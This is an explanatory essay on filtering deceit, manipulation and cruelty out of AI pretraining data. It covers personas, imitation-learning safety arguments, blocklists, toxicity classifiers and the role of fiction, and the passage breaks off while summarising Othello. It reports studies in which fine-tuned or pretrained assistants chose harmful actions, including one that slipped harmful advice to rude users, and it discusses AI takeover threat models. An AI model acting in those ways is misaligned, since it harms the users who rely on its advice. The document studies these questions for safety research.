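# Deception, manipulation and cruelty in ordinary text, and what it would take to filter them out of AI training data

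## What a language model takes from the text it is trained on

Large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text piece by piece. They learn to do this from a corpus, an enormous body of existing writing including websites, books, forum posts, news archives and computer code. Some of its writers lied to, manipulated or abused their readers. Many others, for legitimate reasons, described people who did these things.

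One proposal for making models safer is source filtering, which means identifying the authors, accounts and websites that do harm and leaving out everything they wrote. Developers already exclude some websites this way. Whether the method could rid a model of deceit, manipulation and cruelty depends on how a model learns such behaviour and where the behaviour appears in the training text.

### Predicting the next token

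A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as this conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$. The training software then computes a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and rises to 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A training run repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

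The training loss measures only how well a model predicts the text, not whether the text is true or kind. Good predictions require more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting the worked solution to 347 × 28 requires multiplication. They also print a short story completed by a version of Claude that had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he has wanted the same job for months, and David gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. Continuing such a story requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. A model that always predicted frank and generous colleagues would do badly on this story and on much real office correspondence. When people lie in the training text, a model has to predict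 their lies to predict the text accurately.

Andreas tested the underlying idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Three kinds of author wrote it in equal parts: some believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and some believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each article came from a single author and carried no label. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten statements long. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time. The network learned to infer the type of author because this made the next statement easier to predict.

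Real corpora are much messier, and the evidence from real models is weaker. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) used the internal state of a model named Alpaca, after it had read a question but before it answered, to predict whether its answer would be true. Their predictions had an F1 score (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) of about 65%, which is modestly better than guessing. They found stronger evidence when they fine-tuned Alpaca, which means training it further on a small, chosen dataset. After fine-tuning on questions with true answers, its rate of truthful answers to factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. Since the two sets of questions shared no facts, the training must have shifted something general. Joshi and colleagues think it was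 a truthful or untruthful persona, though they concede that superficial patterns in the test could help explain the result. Many of the test's questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer.

### From base model to assistant

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because their writing changes with the situation in a consistent way. A model can learn personas from fictional characters as well as from real people.

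A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues documents in whatever voice the opening suggests. Developers can get a rough assistant from it without further training by prompting it with a series of conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully, which it then continues. To make a dependable product, they add post-training, which usually includes fine-tuning on curated conversations and then reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes this change as a move from playing many characters to playing a particular one, the "AI Assistant".

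Marks and colleagues propose that post-training produces that character by selecting and refining a persona the model could already simulate, though they say they do not know how complete this account is. Minder and colleagues describe the resulting persona as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, including those speakers' values. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found features inside GPT-4o that correspond to misaligned characters.

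There is direct evidence that pretraining text affects an assistant's behavior even after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on corpora that differed only in what they contained about AI systems, gave them all the same post-training, and then asked them to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose corpus included extra documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. Removing most of the writing about AI from the corpus also reduced harmful choices, from 45% to 31%, measured before post-training. These experiments varied only writing about AI, and the filter selected documents by subject rather than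 by author, so they support source filtering only indirectly.

### The argument from imitation

The safety case for removing bad authors draws on an older argument about imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025) give its simplest version in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. A system that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, so training that rewards good imitation discourages this behavior. They had earlier proved a related formal result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their imitator is designed to be cautious. It underestimates the probability of each available action and, with the leftover probability, asks the human demonstrator for more data. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time,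 there is an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead.

Training a model to imitate people protects only against things that people do not do, such as causing human extinction. People do commit fraud, so a perfect imitator of humanity would commit some too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) attributes the safety of imitation to aiming exclusively at outputs from "safe humans", and source filtering is an attempt to limit the corpus to such people. If a model does only what the people it imitates do, removing the worst of them from the corpus should remove its worst conduct.

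The inference has known limits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of today's leading models apply reinforcement learning to a purely predictive base model, with a penalty for straying too far from it. Reinforcement learning can produce conduct that nobody in the corpus ever showed, so the argument covers the base model at most. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the base model learns to continue the text of every type of human in the corpus, rather than of one vetted person, and that a prompt may evoke a type who is far from benevolent.

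That second objection is the very thing source filtering hopes to fix. But the fix needs a premise that usually goes unstated: harmful conduct has to sit in sources that someone can separate from the rest. The mixture of authors in Andreas's encyclopedia makes the premise easy to write down. Let $h$ be the text so far, $c$ a possible continuation and $k$ a kind of author. A perfect predictor of the corpus assigns

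$$P(c \mid h) = \sum_k P(k \mid h)\, P_k(c \mid h).$$

A language model predicts how a text will continue by averaging what each kind of author would write next, weighted by the probability that that kind of author wrote the opening. Deleting one kind of author from the training data removes its term from the average and increases the remaining weights so that they still add up to one.

Filtering by source works to the extent that the remaining writers seldom describe the conduct being filtered out. Suppose, with invented figures, that fraudsters wrote 60% of the documents that open with a promise of guaranteed returns, and that 90% of theirs go on to demand quick payment. Novelists, reporters and judges wrote the other 40%, and because they quote or invent such pitches, 70% of their documents continue the same way. A model trained on all these documents would give the demand a probability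 of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. Removing the fraudsters' documents lowers it only to 0.70. This example is simplified, since a real model would also lose some skill from having fewer examples, and an assistant answering an ordinary question starts from a very different opening.

Cohen and Hutter imagine a model continuing a story in which a superintelligent machine conquers the world. They argue that the human author does not know how to conquer the world, so a model imitating the author would produce a story but no working plan. This argument does not apply to deceit, because novelists do know how to write a lie that people would believe.

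### Deception, manipulation and cruelty

Removing these behaviours from training data requires defining them. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its effects and leaves out intention, because it is contentious whether a model can intend to mislead. On this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver comes to hold a belief at odds with the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and thereby benefits the sender or might do so. Because the comparison is with the sender's own belief, someone who passes on a falsehood she believes has not deceived anyone, though a liar whose claim happens to be true may well have. A bluff at poker also meets the definition, because a player with a weak hand raises, the opponent takes the hand for a strong one and folds, and the bluffer collects the pot. Both players know that the game allows bluffing and hardly anyone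 would call it dishonest, but a filter that applied the definition literally would remove poker columns.

Manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness in someone's judgement, such as fear, loneliness or haste, whereas an honest persuader offers reasons to weigh. The ordinary sales pitch is a borderline case. "Only two left at this price", even when true, can be useful information to a buyer who has already decided but pressure on one who is hesitating.

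Cruelty is inflicting suffering for its own sake, or with indifference to it, beyond what a legitimate purpose requires. Harsh punishment is hard to classify. A judge who sends a thief to prison for twenty years causes great suffering on purpose and cites deterrence as the reason. People who agree on every fact of the case can disagree about how much suffering deterrence justifies, and therefore about whether the sentence is cruel.

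In all of these cases, the same words could be judged differently. This is difficult for a classifier, a program that labels text as harmful or harmless, because it usually has little information besides the words.

### One fraud in six documents

A text can contain deception, manipulation or cruelty in four ways. It can be used to deceive, manipulate or abuse its reader or target. It can also depict invented people doing so, report real cases, or explain how to do it, whether for use or for defence.

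In an invented fraud, a man collects money for a currency fund that does not exist, promises returns of 3% a month, and pays early investors with later investors' money. Six documents in a corpus might deal with this fraud or a very similar one.

| Document | What it contains | Kind of text | Harmful author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster's email | A promise of 3% a month, a Friday deadline and the names of two neighbours who have "already joined" | Committing | Yes |
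| A novel | A swindler working on a widow over several chapters, with his private calculations | Depicting | No |
| A court opinion | The email, quoted in full, and an account of where the money went | Reporting | No |
| A newspaper report | What he told his victims, and when they began to doubt him | Reporting | No |
| A consumer warning | The signs of such a scheme, with a specimen email | Teaching, for defence | No |
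| A sales manual | Advice on setting deadlines and mentioning customers who live nearby | Teaching, for use | No |

Of the six texts, only the email has a harmful author. The sales manual comes closest among the other five, and the fraudster may have learned his technique from it, but its advice is lawful if the deadline and the neighbours are real. If it told salesmen to invent the neighbours, its author would be harmful too.

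Even perfect source filtering would remove an email taken from a fraudster's account but leave the same email quoted in a court opinion. The quotation may have been the only copy in the corpus, because private email seldom reaches the open web unless a court, a newspaper or a consumer agency publishes it. Pretraining computes the loss on the quoted sentences exactly as it would on the original. Only the surrounding text differs, and from it a model can learn that such sentences tend to follow phrases like "the defendant wrote". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes making that difference explicit for nearly all ordinary sources by recording them in the form "someone claimed x" before training begins, whereas in standard pretraining the model has to infer it.

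An assistant can pick up behaviour from fictional characters. In the main experiment of *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responded to an insult by slipping harmful advice into a friendly answer. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version fine-tuned only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. The stories were synthetic and made up the entire fine-tuning set, whereas novels could only be a much smaller share of pretraining data. In further experiments, the assistant adopted behaviour more readily from helpful characters, who resembled it, than from dismissive ones. If that holds for real fiction, a kindly financial adviser who cheats one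 client may influence an assistant more than an obvious crook who cheats everybody.

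## Removing harmful authors and sites, and what remains

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, above all Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive records every page's address, but few pages have a reliable record of who wrote them, so developers who filter by source usually filter by site. They use a blocklist of unwanted domains and drop every page from a domain on the list. The check takes very little compute because it needs only the address and can run before text extraction.

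### Blocklists, word lists and classifiers

A common starting point is UT1, a public blocklist from a university in Toulouse that sorts sites into categories. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first language model, lists pornography, malware, phishing and fake news among the categories its developers excluded. Other developers add their own lists. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes blocking domains that spread propaganda, with Russian state-controlled media as the main concern. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking the whole of 5ch.net, a Japanese forum, along with every site where banned expressions appeared on more than a small fraction of pages. The developers acknowledge that their list took in many harmless sites, which they preferred to missing harmful ones.

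In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) describe filtering the corpus behind the Falcon models. They combined existing blocklists into one of 4.6 million domains and scored each web address for suspicious words, weighted by severity. When they inspected commonly used blocklists, they found popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites on them. Blogging platforms are hard to filter by domain because a single domain can host one swindler and thousands of people who write about their gardens.

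Address filters remove very little. *FLUX* (2026) reports that UT1 removed 0.26% of a sample from a 2025 crawl, and that three lists of words banned from addresses removed less than 0.1% more. In the pipeline for *Olmo 3* (2025), address filters removed roughly 1% of the pool. The whole pipeline cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, so developers are willing to discard most of the web, but they do so mainly because the text is of poor quality.

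*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) identified eight filtering strategies, including blocklists, in 55 technical reports on language models. Some developers use only sources they trust, such as Wikipedia, or pages that Reddit users have linked to and upvoted. Others train a classifier to recognise good writing and discard text that looks too different from it. Toxicity classifiers and lists of forbidden words target harmful text more directly. A few teams rely on human reviewers, and several mention an in-house safety policy, often with little detail. The reports for ten of the models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, did not mention any such filtering.

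Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each of about 100,000 English pages. They looked for sentences that named real people, matched the names to a database that lists each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
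| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to pages upvoted on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

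The list of obscene words removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men. Its most frequent matches were words about sex, and across the word lists and toxicity classifiers, the occupation most often removed for Western women was pornographic actor. The hate-speech list's five most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it would remove sentences from histories of the slave trade and from ordinary biographies.

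The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. The two quality filters removed a smaller share of the flagged sentences than random deletion would have. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of the flagged ones, and the one based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

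None of the seven filters tests for deceit. The invented fraudster's email contains no obscenity or insults, so a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag it. A manipulative letter can even be warmer than an honest one. Blocklists with categories for phishing and fake news come closer to doing so, but they cover only sites that somebody has already identified.

### How concentrated harmful conduct is

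Removing authors works best when a few of them write most of the harmful text and little else. On Reddit, a few authors do write most of the harmful text, at least on a strict count, but they also write a lot of other text.

Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, collected 18 months of comments and scored them with Perspective, the Google toxicity classifier in the table above. They called an account abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity, and 3.1% of accounts met that definition. Americans surveyed by Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) for *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* guessed, on average, that the share was above 40%.

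The small figure depends on the strict threshold, however. When Lee and colleagues lowered the score at which a comment counted as harmful, the share of Reddit accounts rose to 13.9% at 0.8 and 33.1% at 0.5.

Even on the strict count, the abusive accounts wrote much that was harmless. They produced 559 million comments, a third of all those on Reddit, and only 14 million of these were toxic. A developer who dropped the accounts would lose about 39 other comments for every toxic one removed. Kumar and colleagues similarly advise against mass bans because the platform would lose so much meaningful conversation.

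Dropping only the worst offenders would keep that conversation but remove few of the toxic comments. Kumar and colleagues sorted about half of the abusive accounts into groups by their behaviour. The "serial abusers", whose median member posted toxic comments 18% of the time, wrote 3.1% of the toxic comments. Occasional abusers wrote about 70% of them, although only 2.4% of a typical member's comments were toxic.

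Ordinary people also turn nasty under some conditions. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) gave 667 people either an easy quiz or one too hard to finish, and told those with the hard quiz that they had done badly. Everyone then commented on a political news article, in a discussion that opened with either civil or abusive comments. After an easy quiz and a civil opening, 35% of participants' posts were trolling, a category broad enough to include irrelevant remarks. The hard quiz, which put people in a bad mood, raised the figure to 49%, an abusive opening raised it to 47%, and the two together raised it to 68%. Everyone had to post at least one comment, so these percentages are hard to apply to real forums, but the differences between them are more informative because the researchers assigned the conditions.

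The same team examined 16.5 million comments on CNN.com. Of the posts that readers flagged as abusive, 26% came from people with no flagged posts in earlier discussions. A blocklist of known offenders would miss these posts. A developer filtering the finished archive by author could still catch them, but would then delete everything a person ever wrote because of a single lapse.

Lying also seems to be highly concentrated among a few people. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. About 60% reported none, while 5.3% of the sample accounted for half of all reported lies. One day's answers may not distinguish habitual liars from people having an unusual day, but HealthDay (2021) reported a later study in which the top 1% kept telling more than 15 lies a day.

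*A Few Prolific Liars* (Serota and Levine, 2014) found a similar pattern among 2,980 British adults. It set the threshold for prolific lying at five lies a day, above which the numbers stopped fitting the statistical pattern for rare, independent events. The 9.7% of people above the threshold averaged 9.18 lies a day, against 1.31 for everyone else. These averages imply that prolific liars told about 43% of all lies. They also told about two thirds of what the survey called "big lies". The other 90% of people, who would not stand out as people to remove, told more than half of all lies and about a third of the big ones.

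These surveys rely on self-reports and cover daily life rather than published writing. Deceit could be more concentrated in text than in conversation, because one fraudster can send a million emails and one website can publish thousands of fake reviews. But a web corpus also contains many small exaggerations in dating profiles, product descriptions and accounts of why somebody left their last job.

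### Where source filtering works

Some sources meet both conditions. A phishing site exists to deceive its visitors, and a developer who drops it loses almost nothing of value. The same is largely true of a network of sites that a government runs to spread falsehoods. Lee and colleagues cite research finding that 1% of Reddit communities started 74% of the conflicts between communities, and that fewer than 0.5% of Facebook users had shared ten or more false news articles. In cases like these, a short blocklist can remove much of the harmful text.

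Removing a whole source, rather than only its harmful pages, may also remove more of a harmful persona. If a model learns a persona from everything one person writes, as Minder and colleagues suggest, then a con man's pleasant posts about fishing are part of the same persona as his frauds, and deleting only the frauds would leave those posts in the corpus. How much this matters in a real corpus is uncertain, since the posts may be on different sites with nothing to connect them.

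Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, checked how much site names help in practice. They took a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens, and used language models to pick out possible extremist speech. Mattheis, a specialist in the subject, read 30 of the candidates closely. She judged 16 to be extremist or hateful, and four were news articles about extremists or terrorists. They estimate that about one document in 2,000 contains extremist or hateful speech. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the whole corpus would contain hundreds of thousands of such documents.

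The 16 documents came from 16 different domains. Most of the plainly extremist sites contributed only one document to the whole sample, and other hateful texts were comments on message boards and general information sites. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that site names have limited value for screening. They make an exception for KiwiFarms, a notorious discussion board that supplied five documents, and think some domain filtering was probably warranted.

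Their sample is too small to settle the point. It holds roughly one in 25,000 of Dolma's documents, so a site that appears once in the sample could have thousands of pages in the corpus, or only a handful. Blocking the 16 domains might therefore remove more than the count in the sample would indicate. The message boards are a bigger problem, because most of what people write there is not extremist. Some threads had also lost the breaks between posts, so a conversation looked like a single text. Nobody can filter these threads by author without going back to the original page.

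None of the 30 documents in the sample contained jihadist narratives. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may have already removed such material, because governments and companies keep lists of banned terrorist organisations and most of those lists concern jihadism. If so, filtering by source had worked before the text reached a corpus. They add that the crawler may simply not have visited sites with such material.

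### The corpus as a weighted mixture

The earlier formula for how a text continues has a simpler counterpart for the corpus as a whole, which shows what removing harmful authors can achieve at best. Let $x$ be a passage of text, $w_a$ the share of the corpus that author $a$ wrote, and $P_a(x)$ the probability that a passage drawn from that author's writing is $x$. The probability of drawing $x$ from the corpus is

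$$P(x) = \sum_a w_a P_a(x), \qquad \sum_a w_a = 1.$$

*Transcendence* (2024), a paper on how a model can outperform the experts it learns from, describes training data as a mixture of this kind, in which every expert has equal weight. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) extends the idea to experts who write about different things. On the web, the weights are very unequal, and source filtering sets some of them to zero.

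Now let $d_a$ be the fraction of author $a$'s text that consists of deceptive speech, whether the author is deceiving someone or quoting or inventing a person who does. The deceptive share of the corpus is $D = \sum_a w_a d_a$. If a developer removes a set of harmful authors $H$, who wrote a share $w_H$ of the text, the share becomes

$$D' = \frac{1}{1 - w_H} \sum_{a \notin H} w_a d_a.$$

The division rescales the remaining weights. The harmful authors' own rate of deception no longer appears in the formula, so $D'$ is the average rate among everyone else.

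Take some invented numbers. Harmful authors write 2% of the text, and 60% of what they write is deceptive. In the other 98%, deceptive speech makes up 1.5%. Before removal the deceptive share is

$$D = 0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.015 = 0.012 + 0.0147 = 0.0267,$$

or 2.67%. After a perfect removal it is 1.5%. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, the developer has deleted 20 billion, of which 12 billion were deceptive, and 14.7 billion deceptive tokens remain. The deceptive share has fallen by 44%, which is a real gain but nowhere near elimination. If the developer finds only half of the harmful authors' text, the share falls no further than 2.09%.

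The result depends heavily on the figures. The next table, whose figures are also invented, keeps the harmful authors' text at 60% deceptive and varies the other two quantities.

| Harmful authors' share of the text | Deceptive share of everyone else's text | Before removal | After removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 2.67% | 1.5% | 44% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.30% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.62% | 1.5% | 7% |

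The second row describes a behaviour that almost nobody depicts or discusses, so source filtering almost completely solves the problem. Deceit doesn't fit that row well, because so many plots and news stories involve it. The third row may be more accurate for a list like UT1, which covers every category of unwanted site and still matched only 0.26% of the sample in *FLUX*. But the list surely misses many harmful authors, so their real share of the web could be much larger.

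The British survey provides real figures for the same calculation, if everyone is given equal weight. Leaving out the prolific liars lowers the average from about 2.1 lies a day to 1.31, a fall of 37%, and the average for big lies from about 0.42 to 0.15, a fall of 64%. If writing resembles what people reported about their daily lives, source filtering would therefore reduce the rate of serious deceit by a larger proportion than the rate of deceit in general.

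What remains after removal includes the everyday lies of ordinary people and the speech of deceivers who appear in other people's work. The second part can be written into the formula by splitting each author's text in two:

$$P_a(x) = (1 - q_a)\, O_a(x) + q_a V_a(x).$$

Here $O_a$ is what the author says in her own voice, $V_a$ is what she writes in the voices of people she quotes or invents, and $q_a$ is the fraction of her text in those voices. For the judge in the earlier example, $V_a$ includes the fraudster's email. To remove the email, a developer would have to remove the judge's own writing too or cut passages from her opinion.

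The share of deceptive text may still understate the effect of source filtering, because removal also changes the context in which deception appears. In the main example, harmful authors wrote 45% of the deceptive text before they were removed. More of the remaining deception appears in stories or quotations, often close to an account of who was lying and what happened as a result. A model that makes good use of this context could learn to recognise deceit without becoming inclined to deceive. The *Story Imprinting* experiment is a reason for caution, because its assistant copied a character's behaviour from text that was clearly fiction.

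## Finding the behaviours in novels, plays and films

After a developer removes harmful authors from the corpus, much of the deceit that remains is by fictional characters. Fiction has been part of the training text since the first modern language models. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) recounts that OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels. It also cites the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Source filtering would leave these novels in the corpus.

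### Deceit in the structure of stories

Most stories need a character who wants something and an obstacle in the way. The obstacle can be a storm or an illness, but a human opponent can plan, and the plan usually works better if the victim doesn't know about it. A reader who knows more than the victim also has a reason to keep reading.

The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp described this pattern in *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928). He compared about a hundred Russian fairy tales and found 31 kinds of action, which he called functions. No tale needed all of them, but they came in much the same order from tale to tale. In the function he called trickery, the villain tries to deceive a victim to gain control of him or his belongings. The victim believes the villain and unknowingly helps him. The villain then commits the villainy itself, such as an abduction, a theft or a murder, which Propp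 thought set the whole tale in motion. Deceit often returns near the end, when a false hero claims credit for what the real hero did. But Propp also found tales without villainy, which begin instead with a lack, such as a prince who needs a bride.

Stith Thompson, an American folklorist, catalogued the small recurring elements of tales from many countries in his *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*. Of its 23 lettered chapters, K covers deceptions, including deceptive bargains, false accusations and impostures, and S covers unnatural cruelty, including cruel relatives and abandoned children. The index shows how many separate plots a filter for deceit would have to recognise, though not how often people told each tale. Such a filter couldn't select stories by subject, as Tice and colleagues could when removing stories about AI, because people lie in stories on every subject.

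Thompson's deceptions also include escapes, in which the liar is often the hero. Gretel pretends not to understand the oven so that the witch will lean in and show her, and Odysseus tells the Cyclops that his name is Nobody. A filter that removed only villains would keep both lies, along with a good deal of violence. In *Violence Depicted in Superhero-Based Films Stratified by Protagonist/Antagonist and Gender*, five viewers coded ten films and found that the main heroes committed 22.7 violent acts an hour and their opponents 17.5. The heroes' conduct may matter more than the villains' if an assistant copies helpful characters more readily than unpleasant ones, as the *Story Imprinting* experiments suggest.

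### Counts from scripts and subtitles

Researchers can count behaviours in films by having viewers log what characters do or using programs to search what they say. For *Themes Depicted in Top-grossing Rated-R Films Released from 2012 to 2017* (Watts, Loloi and colleagues, 2020), five reviewers independently watched 25 films. They recorded dishonesty 2.3 times an hour, or four or five times in a two-hour film, and honesty 1.4 times an hour. Characters used a lethal weapon 4.4 times an hour. These films were commercial hits for adult audiences, so the rates probably don't hold for films in general.

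Manipulation is harder to count. For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) searched 617 film scripts for dialogues in which one character uses language to control another's state of mind for personal benefit. They looked for 175 phrases typical of manipulators, such as "nobody cares about me", and used GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller classifier to find more candidates. Seventeen students then labelled the dialogues, three to each. The finished dataset has 4,000 dialogues, about 2,800 of which were judged manipulative by a majority of their labellers.

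That proportion doesn't measure how common manipulation is in film, because the researchers searched for it. The count does give a rough minimum of about four and a half manipulative dialogues per script, or a little over three if only unanimous verdicts count, because the search must have missed some. The labellers all agreed on 73% of the dialogues. Their agreement score, Fleiss' kappa, was 0.596, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

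The language models of the time did badly at the same task. The researchers checked 1,378 dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had flagged and found only 464 of them manipulative. Of the 899 dialogues that all three labellers had called harmless, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 and Llama-2-13B flagged 879. The GPT models tended to mistake swearing for manipulation. On the unanimous dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo was right 66% of the time when given no examples, whereas a program that called every dialogue manipulative would have scored 69%. Fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on the dataset raised its accuracy to 77%. Current models are far more capable, but they would still face dialogues that people disagree about. Emotional tone is also little help, since joy and anger were the most common emotions in both the manipulative and the harmless dialogues.

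Film manipulators also speak more neatly than real ones. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) describes the film dialogue as often dramatised or stylised. It introduces a later dataset of 5,000 dialogues from web videos, which have more of the hesitations, interruptions and unfinished sentences of ordinary talk. A classifier trained only on scripts might therefore miss manipulation between real people, and a model may learn a rather theatrical kind of manipulation from them.

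The largest available count of cruelty concerns killing. *Trends of Violence in Movies During the Past Half Century* (Fotouhi, Tohidi and colleagues, JAMA Pediatrics) searched the subtitles of 166,534 English-language films released from 1970 to 2020 for verbs such as "kill" and "murder". *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased* (Gardiner) explains that the search counted these verbs only in active statements such as "She killed X". It left out passives, negations and questions, along with other violent verbs such as "shoot" and "stab". Such statements appeared in 6.97% of the films. *The words in movies are shifting, and it’s not good news* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Brad Bushman, one of the researchers, as saying that killing verbs became 1.7 times as frequent over the period. They became more frequent in non-crime films too.

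Seven per cent seems low for a medium that depicts so many murders, and the method probably explains much of that. Subtitles record speech, so the method misses a stabbing that nobody mentions. It also counts speech that isn't cruel, such as a detective naming the murderer. A developer who filtered scripts by verbs of killing would make the same two errors.

### What novels add to a model

Dropping all fiction would avoid these difficulties, and little would be lost if a model could learn the same things from other text. Roland and So tested what novels contribute by training two versions of BERT, a small language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. Each version was trained from scratch on 2 billion words. One read only Wikipedia. The other read 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500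 million words of novels from Smashwords, a website that sells mainly self-published books.

They tested both versions on 50,000 passages from novels that neither had seen. The Wikipedia model guessed 54% of the hidden words and the model with novels guessed 66%. The average loss fell from 2.38 to 1.66, a gain that Roland and So put at 1.03 bits per word. Since the loss is $-\log p$, these averages correspond to typical probabilities for the correct word of

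$$e^{-2.38} \approx 0.09 \quad \text{and} \quad e^{-1.66} \approx 0.19.$$

Reading novels roughly doubled the probability that the model gave to the right word.

The test on unseen Wikipedia articles is more informative than the test on novels, since a model trained with novels should predict novels better. On the Wikipedia articles, that model did slightly worse overall, guessing 63% of the words correctly against 65% for the model trained without novels, but it did consistently better on about two dozen particular words. Eight were pronouns, including "you", "she" and "them". Others were "know", "want", "could", "would", "say" and "asks". It did worse on many proper names, such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie".

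These words suggest that novels helped the model keep track of people. A pronoun usually refers to someone already introduced, so predicting it requires remembering who is present. "Know" and "want" describe what is in somebody's mind, and "could" often concerns what a person might do next. Readers have to track all of this to follow a lie, because they must remember what the liar knows, what the victim believes and what each of them wants. They also have to track much of it to follow an ordinary scene, such as a birthday party.

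Roland and So also had each model generate sentences. The Wikipedia model wrote about elections, chart positions and hockey leagues. About half of the sentences from the model trained with novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions. Roland and So then ranked passages from the unseen novels by how much training on fiction had improved the predictions, and took the top passage from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had more than one character. Nearly all came from a turning point in the story, such as a fight, a love scene or the discovery of a clue, and most involved conflict between characters or its relief. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and concludes that he wants to argue. Nobody deceives anyone in that scene, but a liar who controls his face is relying on other people to make this kind of inference.

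The experiment supports keeping fiction more strongly than keeping villains. Roland and So compared novels with an encyclopedia, not novels that contain liars with novels that don't, and they did not test whether either model could recognise a deception. An encyclopedia has very little conversation in it, so letters or forum posts might have taught the model "you" and "want" just as well. BERT is also tiny by current standards, and the novels might add less that is new to a corpus thousands of times larger.

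### *Othello* without the lies

Taking the deceit out of a story makes it easier to see what the deceit contributes. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, the general Othello has just married Desdemona. His ensign Iago, angry that Cassio got the promotion he wanted, convinces Othello that Desdemona and Cassio are lovers. He uses hints, a made-up account of Cassio talking in his sleep, and a handkerchief of Desdemona's that he leaves in Cassio's room. Othello smothers his wife, learns the truth from Iago's wife Emilia, and kills himself.

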